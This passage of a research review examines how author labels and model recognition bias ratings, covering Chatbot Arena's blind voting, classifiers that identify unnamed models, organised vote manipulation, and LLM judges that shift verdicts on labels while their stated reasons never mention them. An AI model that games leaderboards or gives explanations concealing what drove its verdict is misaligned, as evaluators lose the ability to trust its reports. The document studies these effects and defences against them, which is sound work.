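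The difference was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so recognising human art doesn't explain it. Liking a picture also wasn't a good guide to who made it, since AI had made 55.6% of the favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures.

These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so people may have decided that a human made a picture because it moved them, which would be the reverse of a label effect. But the belief may also have come first, especially as people named their favourite only after judging all the pictures.

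Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an earlier poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing its author. Each extra point for quality, on a 7-point scale, was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of guessing "human". This makes the reverse explanation, that people guess "human" because they like a poem, more plausible but doesn't prove it, because a reader may suspect an AI from the first line, before rating the poem. The researchers leave the direction open and propose a test in which people are given an unrelated reason to feel pleased and then reminded of it. If people use pleasure as evidence of a human author, the reminder should weaken the link between pleasure and guessing "human".

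In the two groups of the poetry experiment that received a label, naming a poet as the author raised quality ratings by 0.81 points compared with naming an AI program. People who received no label rated the poems they believed to be human-written 0.89 points higher than those they believed to be AI-written. The two figures are similar, but only the first measures the effect of a label. A survey that compared ratings by who people thought wrote a text could report a large "AI penalty" even if all of it came from people assuming that AI wrote the texts they disliked.

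Blind conditions are harder to interpret with human raters, who may form a belief about the author without any label. Their guesses are usually poor. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 studies, only 2 of 24 estimates for text were clearly better than chance, although many of the studies were small. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' study, who favoured text labelled as human even when the label was false, also couldn't tell human and AI text apart without labels. But a poor guess can still affect a rating. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers who saw no author line estimated that the story took 75 minutes of work, while those who saw Claude's name estimated 6 minutes, so many of the readers without an author line had probably assumed that a person wrote it.

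People who dislike AI art may still like it when nobody labels it. In the picture test, 47% of the respondents most negative about AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80% of that group believed a human had made it. Labels would correct that belief, and Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought less of an image after learning that AI had made it.

As of October 2026, Chen and colleagues cite the EU AI Act's transparency obligations as requiring labels on AI-generated content. The machine-readable marking that Popov describes is a narrower duty, because people reading the content may never see it.

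### The same chatbot under different product names

None of these results show whether people would rate an answer higher under the name ChatGPT than under the name Gemini. A person may trust any AI less than a doctor but have no preference between two AIs. Todasco and Cesare used a label that named Claude, but they compared it only with a human author's name and with no name. A direct test would show people the same answer under the names of rival products, and published experiments of that kind are hard to find.

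The nearest study is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), which varied the version within one product family. Each of 162 people worked with one of three GPT models or one of three Claude models. Beforehand, a web page introduced the model, sometimes under the name of a stronger or weaker version. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. The page also gave a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name.

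Before using the model, people whose page overstated it expected more than those whose page understated it. They rated its intelligence 5.46 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.79 in the other group, and its usefulness and ease of use 4.21 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.96. These are ratings of a description, since nobody had yet seen any output.

Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the first group lowered its ratings and the second raised them. According to Morabito and colleagues, the gap narrowed but did not close. They report neither the size of the remaining gap nor a significance test for it, although the paper's title depends on that gap. Their main statistical result is that ratings changed more when the page had been further from the truth. The same pattern would appear even if the page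 no longer had any influence, because the people who started with the most inflated expectations would lower their ratings the most.

Comparing the groups after use is also difficult because they had used different mixes of models. Nobody can overstate the strongest version or understate the weakest. Of the 54 people with an overstated model, 36 had the weakest in its family and none had the strongest, while of the 54 with an understated model, 36 had the strongest and none had the weakest. This imbalance may explain some differences in behaviour that the paper attributes to the page. On the acronym task, for instance, people with overstated models sent more and shorter messages, perhaps because a weaker model kept giving them poor acronyms.

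The paper also argues that impressions followed expectations rather than results. People's ratings rose when they felt that the model had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two scales), but hardly depended on the quality of their finished work (−0.01 and 0.11). However, GPT-5 scored that quality, and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Such noisy scores would make even a real link between quality and ratings look weak.

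*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) presented the same model under two names and nationalities. In April 2026, 403 US adults debated either government surveillance or social media with a chatbot. Half were told it was "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and half that it was "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's initial view.

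Before the debate, people rated the Chinese chatbot lower on benevolence and integrity, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but just as high on competence. The debate moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the two names. Liu and colleagues could rule out a difference larger than 0.28 standard deviations, though not a smaller one. Ratings of the chatbot's objectivity after the debate didn't differ significantly either. So a label can lower people's trust in an AI without making its arguments noticeably less persuasive. But both names were invented, so the result can't show how years of advertising and experience have affected people's response to the name ChatGPT.

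### Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users disagreed over whether it was better than GPT-4o, and some people arranged blind tests. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site by an anonymous developer that showed visitors pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from each model. Visitors voted over several rounds and then learned which model they had favoured. The results that early users posted on social media were split between the two models, but they are weak evidence because users chose whether to post them.

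Surge AI, a company that collects human ratings of AI models, ran a more careful comparison. Its evaluators talked to GPT-4o and GPT-5 at the same time under the names "Model A" and "Model B", which the company reassigned at random for each conversation. They described each model's personality and gave an overall preference on a 7-point scale. According to a summary of the company's own post, Heiner's *Bringing light to the GPT-4o vs. GPT-5 personality controversy*, 490 people took part in 850 conversations and slightly preferred GPT-4o. They liked its friendly, flattering style and found GPT-5 more professional.

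Like leaderboard voters, who normally see the models' names only after they vote, these people chose between texts without being shown the names. Their votes therefore suggest that people liked GPT-4o partly for its style and not just for its name. The votes don't measure how much the names would have added, because neither test had a condition with the names visible. The voting site could have measured this by showing the true names to a random half of its visitors and false names to the other half.

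## Blind voting in Chatbot Arena and the ways identity leaks

The blind tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 were one-off comparisons. Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena, runs such tests continuously and turns the votes into a widely cited ranking of language models. It hides the models' names until people have voted, but an answer can still reveal which model wrote it, and a voter who recognises the model is no longer judging blind.

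### Which votes count

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, shown only as Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep talking to both before voting for one of the answers, declaring a tie or rejecting both as bad. The site then reveals the models' names. After each vote, the site draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026.

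According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names are revealed affect the ranking. LMSYS, the research group that founded the site, already followed this rule in its launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). In a separate mode called Side by Side, users pick two models by name. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them out of the ranking.

A model may also name itself in its answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a keyword filter that removes conversations containing the names of models or companies, such as Claude or OpenAI. The FAQ doesn't mention this filter, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ranking excluded votes on answers that mention model names. The filter probably discards some harmless conversations, such as a request to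 summarise the news about OpenAI.

Arena therefore has both named and anonymous votes, but there seems to be no published comparison of them. A simple comparison would show little about the effect of the names, because people who choose two models by name may already have a favourite and may ask different questions from people who accept the models the site picks. As with the GPT-5 voting site, Arena could isolate that effect only by showing the names to a random share of voters.

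Hiding model names makes it easier to work out why people complain that a chatbot has got worse. The model may have changed, its reputation may have fallen, or its users may have become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% over the whole period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Voters saw no names, so declining reputation is an unlikely cause. Their standards rose, but their choices between models stayed much the same, with the stronger model's share of decisive votes showing no trend in 2024.

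### From votes to ratings

Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that gives each competitor a single number. It picks the numbers that make the observed votes most probable. On the usual scale, the expected share of votes for Model A against Model B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the difference matters, so adding 50 points to every model would change nothing.

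| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 17 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The method can predict the result between models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, the gaps add up to 200 points, and A should beat C in 76%.

Going the other way, a win rate p corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points.

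### If one voter in twenty recognises a model

Suppose two models are equally good, and 5% of voters recognise one of them and always choose it. The other 95% split evenly. The recognised model's win rate is then

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525,

and its lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.525 / 0.475), or about 17 points.

The 17 points that correspond to a 52.5% win rate matter at the top of the ranking. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall ranking for 16–22 November 2026 with 1,527 points, and Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1,511. An extra 17 points would have put Muse Wonder first. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other.

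Collecting more votes doesn't remove the error. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. If all 1,000 were against equally strong opponents, the standard error would be about 11 points, and a 17-point bonus could be mistaken for noise. With 20,000 votes, the standard error would fall to about 2.5 points, and the bonus would look like a reliable lead.

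The 5% is invented, and the result depends on the other assumptions. If the voters who recognise the model choose it only 80% of the time, its lead shrinks to about 10 points. If another 5% of voters recognise its rival and always choose that, the two groups cancel out. Voters who recognise models therefore distort the scores more when they tend to favour the same model than when they have strong but opposing preferences.

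Voluntary voting could make the lead larger. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data reflect users' decisions to vote as well as their preferences. If the 5% who recognise their favourite always vote and everyone else votes half the time, those fans cast 9.5% of the votes and the model's lead grows to about 33 points.

### What gives a model away

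The most obvious leak is a model's description of itself. When Huang and colleagues asked seven models "Who are you?", the answers named the right model family or company 92% to 100% of the time. They usually gave the family, such as Llama, but not the version. Arena's filter should catch most of these answers.

Voters may still recognise a model by its writing style when its name is hidden. In the authorship study that introduced the Queneau experiment, Desai and colleagues had two models describe what distinguishes each lab's writing. The models listed habits such as one-line paragraphs in stories, a missing comma before the last item in a list, spaces around dashes, and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. Few readers would notice the quotation marks, but a regular user might well recognise the short paragraphs.

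Speed is another possible clue. If the answers appear on screen as the models generate them, a long wait may suggest a model that reasons before it answers. A voter could use this to narrow down the candidates without reading the answers.

Arena also shows users the models' names after each vote, so they can learn to connect a style with a name. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, but one session had 118 votes. People who ask every model the same favourite question may learn faster, since they can compare the answers directly. Arena says that around 70% of each month's prompts are fresh, so around 30% are not.

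Such voters will probably recognise a model family more easily than a version. They may be able to tell that an answer comes from Claude, for example, without knowing which Claude. A preference for the name would then raise the scores of all Anthropic's models relative to their rivals without changing their order among themselves.

### How accurately programs identify unnamed models

Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a simple classifier could identify, with more than 95% accuracy, which model wrote an answer. They gave 22 models the same prompts and collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt. They then trained a separate classifier for each pair of prompt and target model to distinguish the target's answers from a mixture of the other models' answers.

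Counting how often each word appeared in a response was enough to identify the target model with 92% to 96% accuracy on ordinary English prompts, depending on the model. The number of words alone gave 67% to 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was higher on mathematics questions and prompts in some other languages, and it passed 95% for most models with the best prompts.

This setting was easier than ordinary voting because the classifier had been trained on many answers to the same prompt and half of the test answers came from the target. Suppose instead that a site draws equally from 100 models, and a classifier is right 95% of the time, whoever wrote the answer. Out of 10,000 answers, it would correctly flag 95 of the target's 100 and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 16% of the flagged answers would be the target's.

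In *InterPol* (March 2026), Cho and Kim dealt with the first problem by testing their program on prompts it had not been trained on. They trained a small language model to score a target model's answers higher than other models' answers. For the hardest training examples, they built partial imitations of the target. In the test, the program had to pick which of two answers to a new prompt came from the target. The table gives its accuracy on prompts from Arena users, along with that of some older methods.

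| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 55.6% | 79.2% | 63.9% |
| Word counts | 70.9% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Best older method | 89.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% |
| InterPol | 90.8% | 100% | 94.6% |

Word counts did much worse here than in the 2025 study, probably because the prompts were new. But InterPol and the best older method for each target were still right about 90% of the time or more. The paper reports an average relative gain in accuracy of 32% over the average of six older methods, two of which looked only at length. Over the best older method for each target, the gain was 1 to 4 percentage points on Arena prompts and 12 to 16 points on a standard set of instructions.

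Hiding the prompt from the program barely changed its accuracy for Gemini and Claude, but lowered it from 90.8% to 87.9% for GPT-4o. So the clues are mostly in the answer itself, and the program isn't just checking how well each model handled the question. The tests covered only single exchanges in English text, and the program could always rely on one of the two answers coming from the target model, which Arena voters can't do.

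Neither study tested people. A program that counts hundreds of words can pick up patterns that no reader would notice, and people are usually poor even at telling AI text from human text. The results show that the answers contain enough information to identify the model that wrote them, but nobody seems to have measured how many voters use that information.

### Honest fans and organised manipulation

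An honest voter can favour a recognisable model in two ways. One voter likes GPT-4o's friendly tone and votes for the friendlier answer, which is a preference about the text that a blind test is supposed to record. Another recognises the tone, remembers that they trust OpenAI, and gives the answer the benefit of the doubt. This is a label effect, similar to the one a product name might have if it were shown. Both voters cast the same vote, and the second may not know that recognising the model influenced them.

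Organised manipulation is different because the voters don't care which answer is better. In simulations with past Arena data, Huang and colleagues found that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the order of leading models if the site had no defences. Cho and Kim found in their simulations that better methods of identifying models reduce the effort needed by about 19% on average compared with older methods. Both studies ran entirely offline, and Cho and Kim describe their figures as evidence of relative risk, not as estimates of the effort needed to attack the real site.

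Huang and colleagues told Arena's developers about the problem in August 2024, and three people who wrote Arena's founding paper joined the study. By the time the study came out, the site already had bot protection, limits on how fast a user could act and checks for suspicious users, and it was adding CAPTCHAs and logins. In a note in the paper, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking in this way.

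That is only mildly reassuring, because a careful manipulator would be hard to notice. One proposed check compares each user's votes with the usual pattern. In simulations, it caught crude attackers but missed those whose other votes looked normal. Adding random noise to the published ratings helped expose these subtler attackers but made the public ranking less accurate.

These measures do little about honest fans. A login proves that a fan is a real person, and a limit on votes doesn't affect someone who votes three times. A stricter statistical check might remove people with unusual but sincere tastes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) lists three sources of poor votes: apathetic users, adversarial users, and arbitrary choices between answers of similar quality. An honest fan's votes fit none of these categories. They push one model up, whereas random votes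 from apathetic users pull every model's win rate towards 50%.

Huang and colleagues propose several defences, one of which might help with both problems. A site could reject prompts that people have used before, or give less weight to votes on them. Manipulators could then no longer rely on a prepared question, and honest voters would have fewer chances to recognise a model from its usual answer to a favourite question. However, the site would also lose votes from people who reuse a question because it is a good test.

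Hiding model names also doesn't stop a lab from choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for letting some developers test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best. Arena replied that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. It estimated the resulting advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this advantage disappears as new votes come in. Arena now marks such scores as preliminary until a released model has enough new votes. New votes correct for a lucky sample, but they would not remove an advantage that came from voters recognising the model, because new voters can recognise it too.

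### SEAL Showdown hides the names for one exchange

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, launched a rival ranking in September 2025. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which people openly choose which model to talk to. The application occasionally asks them to compare two answers to their latest message, one from the model they were already using and one from another model that the system selects. Users can decline before they see either answer.

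The application hides both models' names during the comparison and reveals them after the vote. The conversation then continues from the winning answer, and the application suggests switching to the winning model. After a tie, the conversation continues from the current model's answer.

This arrangement reflects everyday use better than a testing site does, but it is less blind. The user knows one of the two models by name and has just been reading its answers. If one of the new answers continues in the same tone and layout, the user can easily guess which model wrote it. Users may also have picked that model because they like it.

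Scale AI partly allows for this. Its rating formula includes a term for whether an answer came from the model already in use, which should correct for the average advantage or disadvantage of familiarity. But a single term can't account for differences in how familiarity affects each model. If familiarity adds 10 points for most models and 30 for one with especially loyal users, a correction near the average would leave that model almost 20 points too high in comparisons where it is the familiar one. Scale AI doesn't state the size of the familiarity effect in the report.

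Showdown also adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Length was strongly associated with votes. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought.

The adjustments changed the order considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, mostly because of its long answers, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. In the final ranking, GPT-5 Chat led the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.1 by 19 points, only slightly more than the 17 points in the recognition example.

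### Why adjusting for style doesn't hide the author

Arena has offered a similar adjustment since August 2024, when LMSYS (2024) introduced it under the name "style control". It covers the length of the answers and their numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. The method adds the differences in these features to the Bradley-Terry calculation. *RSI Arena* (2026), which follows Arena's method for its own ranking, gives the formula for each feature as

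(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B),

where f_A and f_B are the two amounts. An answer of 600 tokens against one of 400 gives 200 / 1,000, or 0.2. The calculation then estimates how much such a difference usually affects the vote and subtracts that from the models' ratings. A gap of 100 points now means that the better model should win 64% of votes when the two answers have the same style.

This adjustment happens after the vote, so the voter still sees the long answer, the headings and the bold text, and can use them to work out which model wrote it. Adjusting for loading time has the same limitation. To hide a model's speed, a site would have to hold back the faster answer until both were ready.

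The calculation also can't separate recognition from quality. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A writes longer answers, which win it 57% of the votes and a lead of 50 points. Now suppose that 5% of voters also recognise A from its wording and always choose it. Its share rises to 59% and its lead to 65 points. A perfect adjustment for length would remove 50 points but leave the 15 from recognition, because A gets that bonus however long its answer is, just as it would get a bonus for better answers. The adjustment would remove some of the recognition bonus only if voters recognised A mainly by the length of its answers.

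*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes from compar:IA, a French government-backed site where people compare unnamed models. It measured readability, vocabulary variety and sentence structure as well as formatting and length, and found that many of these features' associations with votes overlap. Adjusting a ranking for all these features helps, but can still miss a model's favourite phrase or typical choice of example.

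A model can be identifiable even when its answers have almost no style. *Forty Questions* (2026) gave ten models random code names and asked each about 95 questions with one-word answers. A program identified all ten from their answers, and eight when it used only the 20 most revealing questions. Arena voters don't see that many answers from one model before voting, so the experiment is weak evidence about what ordinary voters can identify. But one-word answers can't contain headings, lists or long explanations, so a style adjustment would have had nothing to correct.

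## Countermeasures for model judges

Someone who runs a model judge has more control over it than Arena has over its voters. They can choose the model, what it reads and how it reaches a verdict, and they can correct the scores afterwards.

### Removing names and metadata

Deleting the label is the most reliable way to remove a label effect, because a judge can't react to a label it never sees. This works even if the effect varies from one text to another, and the developer doesn't need to know which way the judge is biased. It also works when every available judge is biased in the same direction. Sun and colleagues found that all eight of their model judges rated an answer as more trustworthy when it was labeled as human-written, so switching to another of those judges would not have helped.

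Labels can remain in places that are easy to overlook. Popov's judges reacted to filenames, and in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, placing code in the judge's own earlier message mattered more than stating who wrote it. A careful evaluator therefore renames the files, strips the metadata, pastes every text into the user's message, removes sentences in which a model names itself, and keeps a separate key to match scores to authors later. A plain filename may lower scores, as it often did in Popov's data, but it doesn't single out any author if every text has the same one.

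Deleting the labels doesn't stop the judge from reacting to the text itself. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges favoured their own answers even when no names appeared. Deleting labels also discards information that is sometimes relevant, such as the past record of a programmer whose code the judge can't fully test.

### Asking judges for reasons

A developer who can't remove every label might ask the judge to explain its verdicts, then look for any mention of the author. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this would work. Six models each compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of creative texts from LitBench. The researchers gave each text an invented fact about its type of source (human, expert, language model or unknown), its date (1950 or 2025), or its author's age, gender,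 ethnicity or education. The judges gave a verdict and a brief reason, then did so again with the facts swapped between the two texts.

The paper defines its verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change after the swap, but its tables give the net change. For example, in *The Silent Judge*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and in 42% when the dates were swapped. The net shift is 30 points, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. The true number is higher if some verdicts moved towards the older date.

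In the paper, the labels shifted verdicts by an average of about 18 points on factual answers and 23 on creative texts. The judges mentioned the label in only 10% and 2% of their explanations, respectively. The next table shows the results for creative texts when one label was "human" and the other "language model".

| Judge | Net shift towards the text labelled human | Explanations that mentioned the label |
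|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 points | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 points | 0% |

With only 100 pairs, the smallest shifts could be due to chance, but the largest could not.

How often a model mentioned a label was also a poor guide to how much the label influenced it. On the factual questions, Gemma and Qwen produced about 93% of the mentions. Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping that label produced a net shift of only 3 points. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points towards creative texts dated 2025 and never mentioned the date, so a developer who counted mentions would have missed one of the largest effects in the study.

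*The Silent Judge* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and neither model mentioned the labels in its explanations. But swapping the labels on two answers shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points when the labels were "expert" and "unknown", and by 7 points when they were "human" and "unknown".

Neither study shows that the judges were hiding anything. The prompt asked why the chosen text was better, so a natural reply would discuss the text, and the researchers didn't ask the judges whether the label had affected them. Still, someone checking a judge can detect the effect by swapping the labels, but usually not by reading the explanations.

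### Writing the evidence before the verdict

A judge that gives its verdict first can make up reasons for it afterwards. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tests a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, quoting passages as support. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only these notes, which it can no longer edit, and the totals decide the verdict.

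The study compared this protocol with a direct verdict and with a version that lists the same four criteria but doesn't lock any notes. The judges were five small open models. In the main test they compared 1,000 pairs of summaries, and a single model had written both summaries in each pair. The labels called one summary the work of a language model and the other the work of an older, "traditional" program. Since neither assignment was accurate, the conditions that the paper calls "true" and "flipped" were simply two opposite ways of placing the names. A further condition used placebo labels. These are averages over the five judges:

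| Labels | Direct verdict: chose summary 1 | Listed criteria: declared a tie | Proof-Before-Preference: declared a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 76% | 89% |
| "True" | 92% | 14% | 89% |
| "Flipped" | 86% | 14% | 89% |
| Placebo | 76% | 16% | 89% |

When judges gave direct verdicts, all three sets of labels pushed them towards summary 1 on average, even though the "true" and "flipped" labels gave it opposite names. The judges seem to have reacted more to the presence of labels than to their content. Listing criteria gave sensible results without labels but did little to reduce the effect of labels when they were present. Under Proof-Before-Preference, the labels had almost no effect.

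Ties were the right answer for most of these pairs. Two people checked 100 of them, and one called 94 ties and the other 92. But a judge that always answered "tie" would look just as robust, and the paper doesn't report how often the protocol picks the better of two clearly unequal summaries. The judge can also see the labels while it writes its notes, so locking the notes could preserve a bias already in them.

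In another test, called reveal-after, the judges gave a verdict under the "flipped" labels and then saw the "true" ones. With direct verdicts, they changed their answer in 76% to 85% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. What the labels said doesn't easily explain the higher rates, because the same judges mostly chose summary 1 whichever way the labels were assigned. They may have taken the correction as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

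The study also gave judges two copies of the same summary under different labels, and they declared a tie about 98% of the time. A test that uses only identical texts could therefore miss a label effect that appears when the wording differs even slightly.

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) measured how much locking evidence worsened the verdicts of two stronger judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The judges compared 1,500 pairs of answers for which people's preferences were known. In the locked version, the model wrote notes in one call and gave its verdict in another, which included the notes but not the answers. This is stricter than instructing the judge to rely on the notes.

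Locking lowered agreement with people from 76.0% to 71.7% for Claude and from 75.6% to 70.0% for GPT-5, compared with asking for criteria, evidence and a verdict in a single call. It also roughly doubled the share of verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places, to 18.9% for Claude and 15.9% for GPT-5. The notes probably left out details that the final call needed. For Claude, the locked version used more than three times as many tokens as an ordinary verdict.

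Singh's prompts contained no author labels, so the experiment can't show whether locking reduces the labels' effect. An evaluator who can delete the labels has little reason to accept the loss of accuracy that locking causes. Asking for evidence in the same call as the verdict did no measurable harm.

### Swapping the labels and averaging

If the labels can't be removed, for example because a system outside the evaluator's control adds them, the evaluator can show each text under each label and average the scores. Suppose text A deserves 6.0 and text B deserves 6.1, while label X adds 0.4 points and label Y subtracts 0.2. If A appears only under X and B only under Y, A scores 6.4 and B scores 5.9, so the worse text ranks higher. Averaged over both labels, A scores 6.1 and B scores 6.2, which restores the correct order and the 0.1-point difference.

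| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled X, B labelled Y | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| A labelled Y, B labelled X | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Average | 6.1 | 6.2 |

The top row alone would put A ahead by half a point. The averages put B ahead by 0.1, which is the correct margin. Both averages are 0.1 too high, because the mean of +0.4 and −0.2 is +0.1, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

The method works here because each label has the same effect on both texts. Suppose instead that X adds 0.8 to A and still adds 0.4 to B. A now scores 6.8 and 5.8, which averages 6.3, and wrongly beats B's 6.2. In general, if a text deserves q, and the two labels change its score by x and y, its average is

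q + (x + y)/2.

The bias cancels only if x + y is the same for both texts. Popov found document-specific effects that break this condition. Repeating the same judgments doesn't fix the problem, but averaging over many texts by each author reduces it if these effects are unrelated to who wrote the text. Swapping labels therefore works better for comparing two models than for grading a single essay.

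Position bias has the same structure. *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical method for analysing judgments, uses θ for a judge's preference for text A and β for its bias towards whichever text comes first. When A comes first, the log-odds of a verdict for A (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a verdict for B) are 2(θ + β). Testing only this order gives the sum of θ and β, so a strong preference can't be distinguished from a strong position bias. When B comes first, the log-odds of a verdict for A are 2(θ − β), and the two results together determine both values. If they are 1.0 and −0.2, θ is 0.2 and β is 0.3. This too assumes that the bias is the same in both orders.

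Swapping the order of two texts doesn't correct for label bias if each label moves with its text. To separate label bias from position bias, an evaluator needs four prompts for each pair, covering both orders under both assignments of the labels. *The Silent Judge* used only two, swapping the labels but keeping the stories in the same order. GPT-4o chose the first story in 78% of pairs when that story carried the human label and the second carried the language-model label, and in 62% after the labels were swapped. The average of 70% balances the labels, but it could mean either that the first stories were better or that GPT-4o favoured the first position.

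Letting the judge declare a tie also helps. A judge that must choose, and picks A 60% of the time, might prefer A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. Or it might prefer A in 40%, prefer B in 20%, and have no preference in the remaining 40%, which it splits evenly. *BayesJudge* proves that forced choices by human raters can't distinguish these two cases, and the same logic applies to models.

### Rewriting the text

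Swapping names does not stop a judge from recognising its own style. Mahbub and Feng (*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, 2025) tried to disguise that style. Their judges read long passages with multiple-choice questions and chose between two models' answers, one right and one wrong, each with a short reason. In the most important cases, the judge's own answer was wrong, and another model replaced two words in it with synonyms. The table shows how often four of the judges then chose the correct answer over their own.

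| Judge | Original wording | Two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The gains are real but modest. Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

The same change can make a judge decide against its own correct answer. Across both kinds of case, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and fell for three. DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, at 2.8%, although it particularly needed a remedy because it clearly overrated its own answers. Its win rate was 73% by its own verdicts and 66% by the correct answers.

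Changing two words reduces self-preference a little, but removing every difference in style increased it. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They suggest that when style no longer separates the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with, which is usually its own. Style still matters, since the three stronger judges became more likely to choose their rival's correct option when they wrote the reason for it. But rewriting can't remove a judge's agreement with an answer without changing what the answer says.

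The synonyms also probably did not always work by reducing self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the setup with their control for questions that are hard to judge. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B voted for their own wrong answers with average probabilities of 33.5% and 30.0%, but their probabilities of voting for other models' wrong answers were 7.6 and 6.5 percentage points higher. On average, then, these two judges had no excess preference for their own answers that the synonyms could have removed. Llama 4 Scout had an excess preference of 6.5 points.

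Rewriting might also lower a text's score by making the text worse. Mahbub and Feng had 30 annotators compare the original and altered versions of 500 answers without knowing which was which, and the 2,500 comparisons showed no difference in quality. Judges that hadn't written the answers also reacted much less to the synonyms than judges that had. These results are fairly reassuring for short answers about a passage, but the exact words of a poem or a contract are part of what the judge should assess.

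A program can check whether restyling code has changed its meaning. Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle Python solutions and discarded the 2% whose output no longer matched the original. After the restyling, two judges were at least as good as before at rejecting their own faulty code, whichever model they were compared with. However, some of the percentages seem to come from only about 14 cases.

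### Changing the judge

Adding a reminder to the prompt is the easiest way to try to change a judge's behaviour, but it may have no effect. In *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three models from other families provided reference verdicts. Llama sometimes voted for its own summary against the reference verdict, and reminding it about self-preference changed none of those votes.

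The researchers then tried steering, which alters a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. In one version, they averaged the activations for votes with and without the bias and took the difference:

steering vector = average for unbiased votes − average for biased votes.

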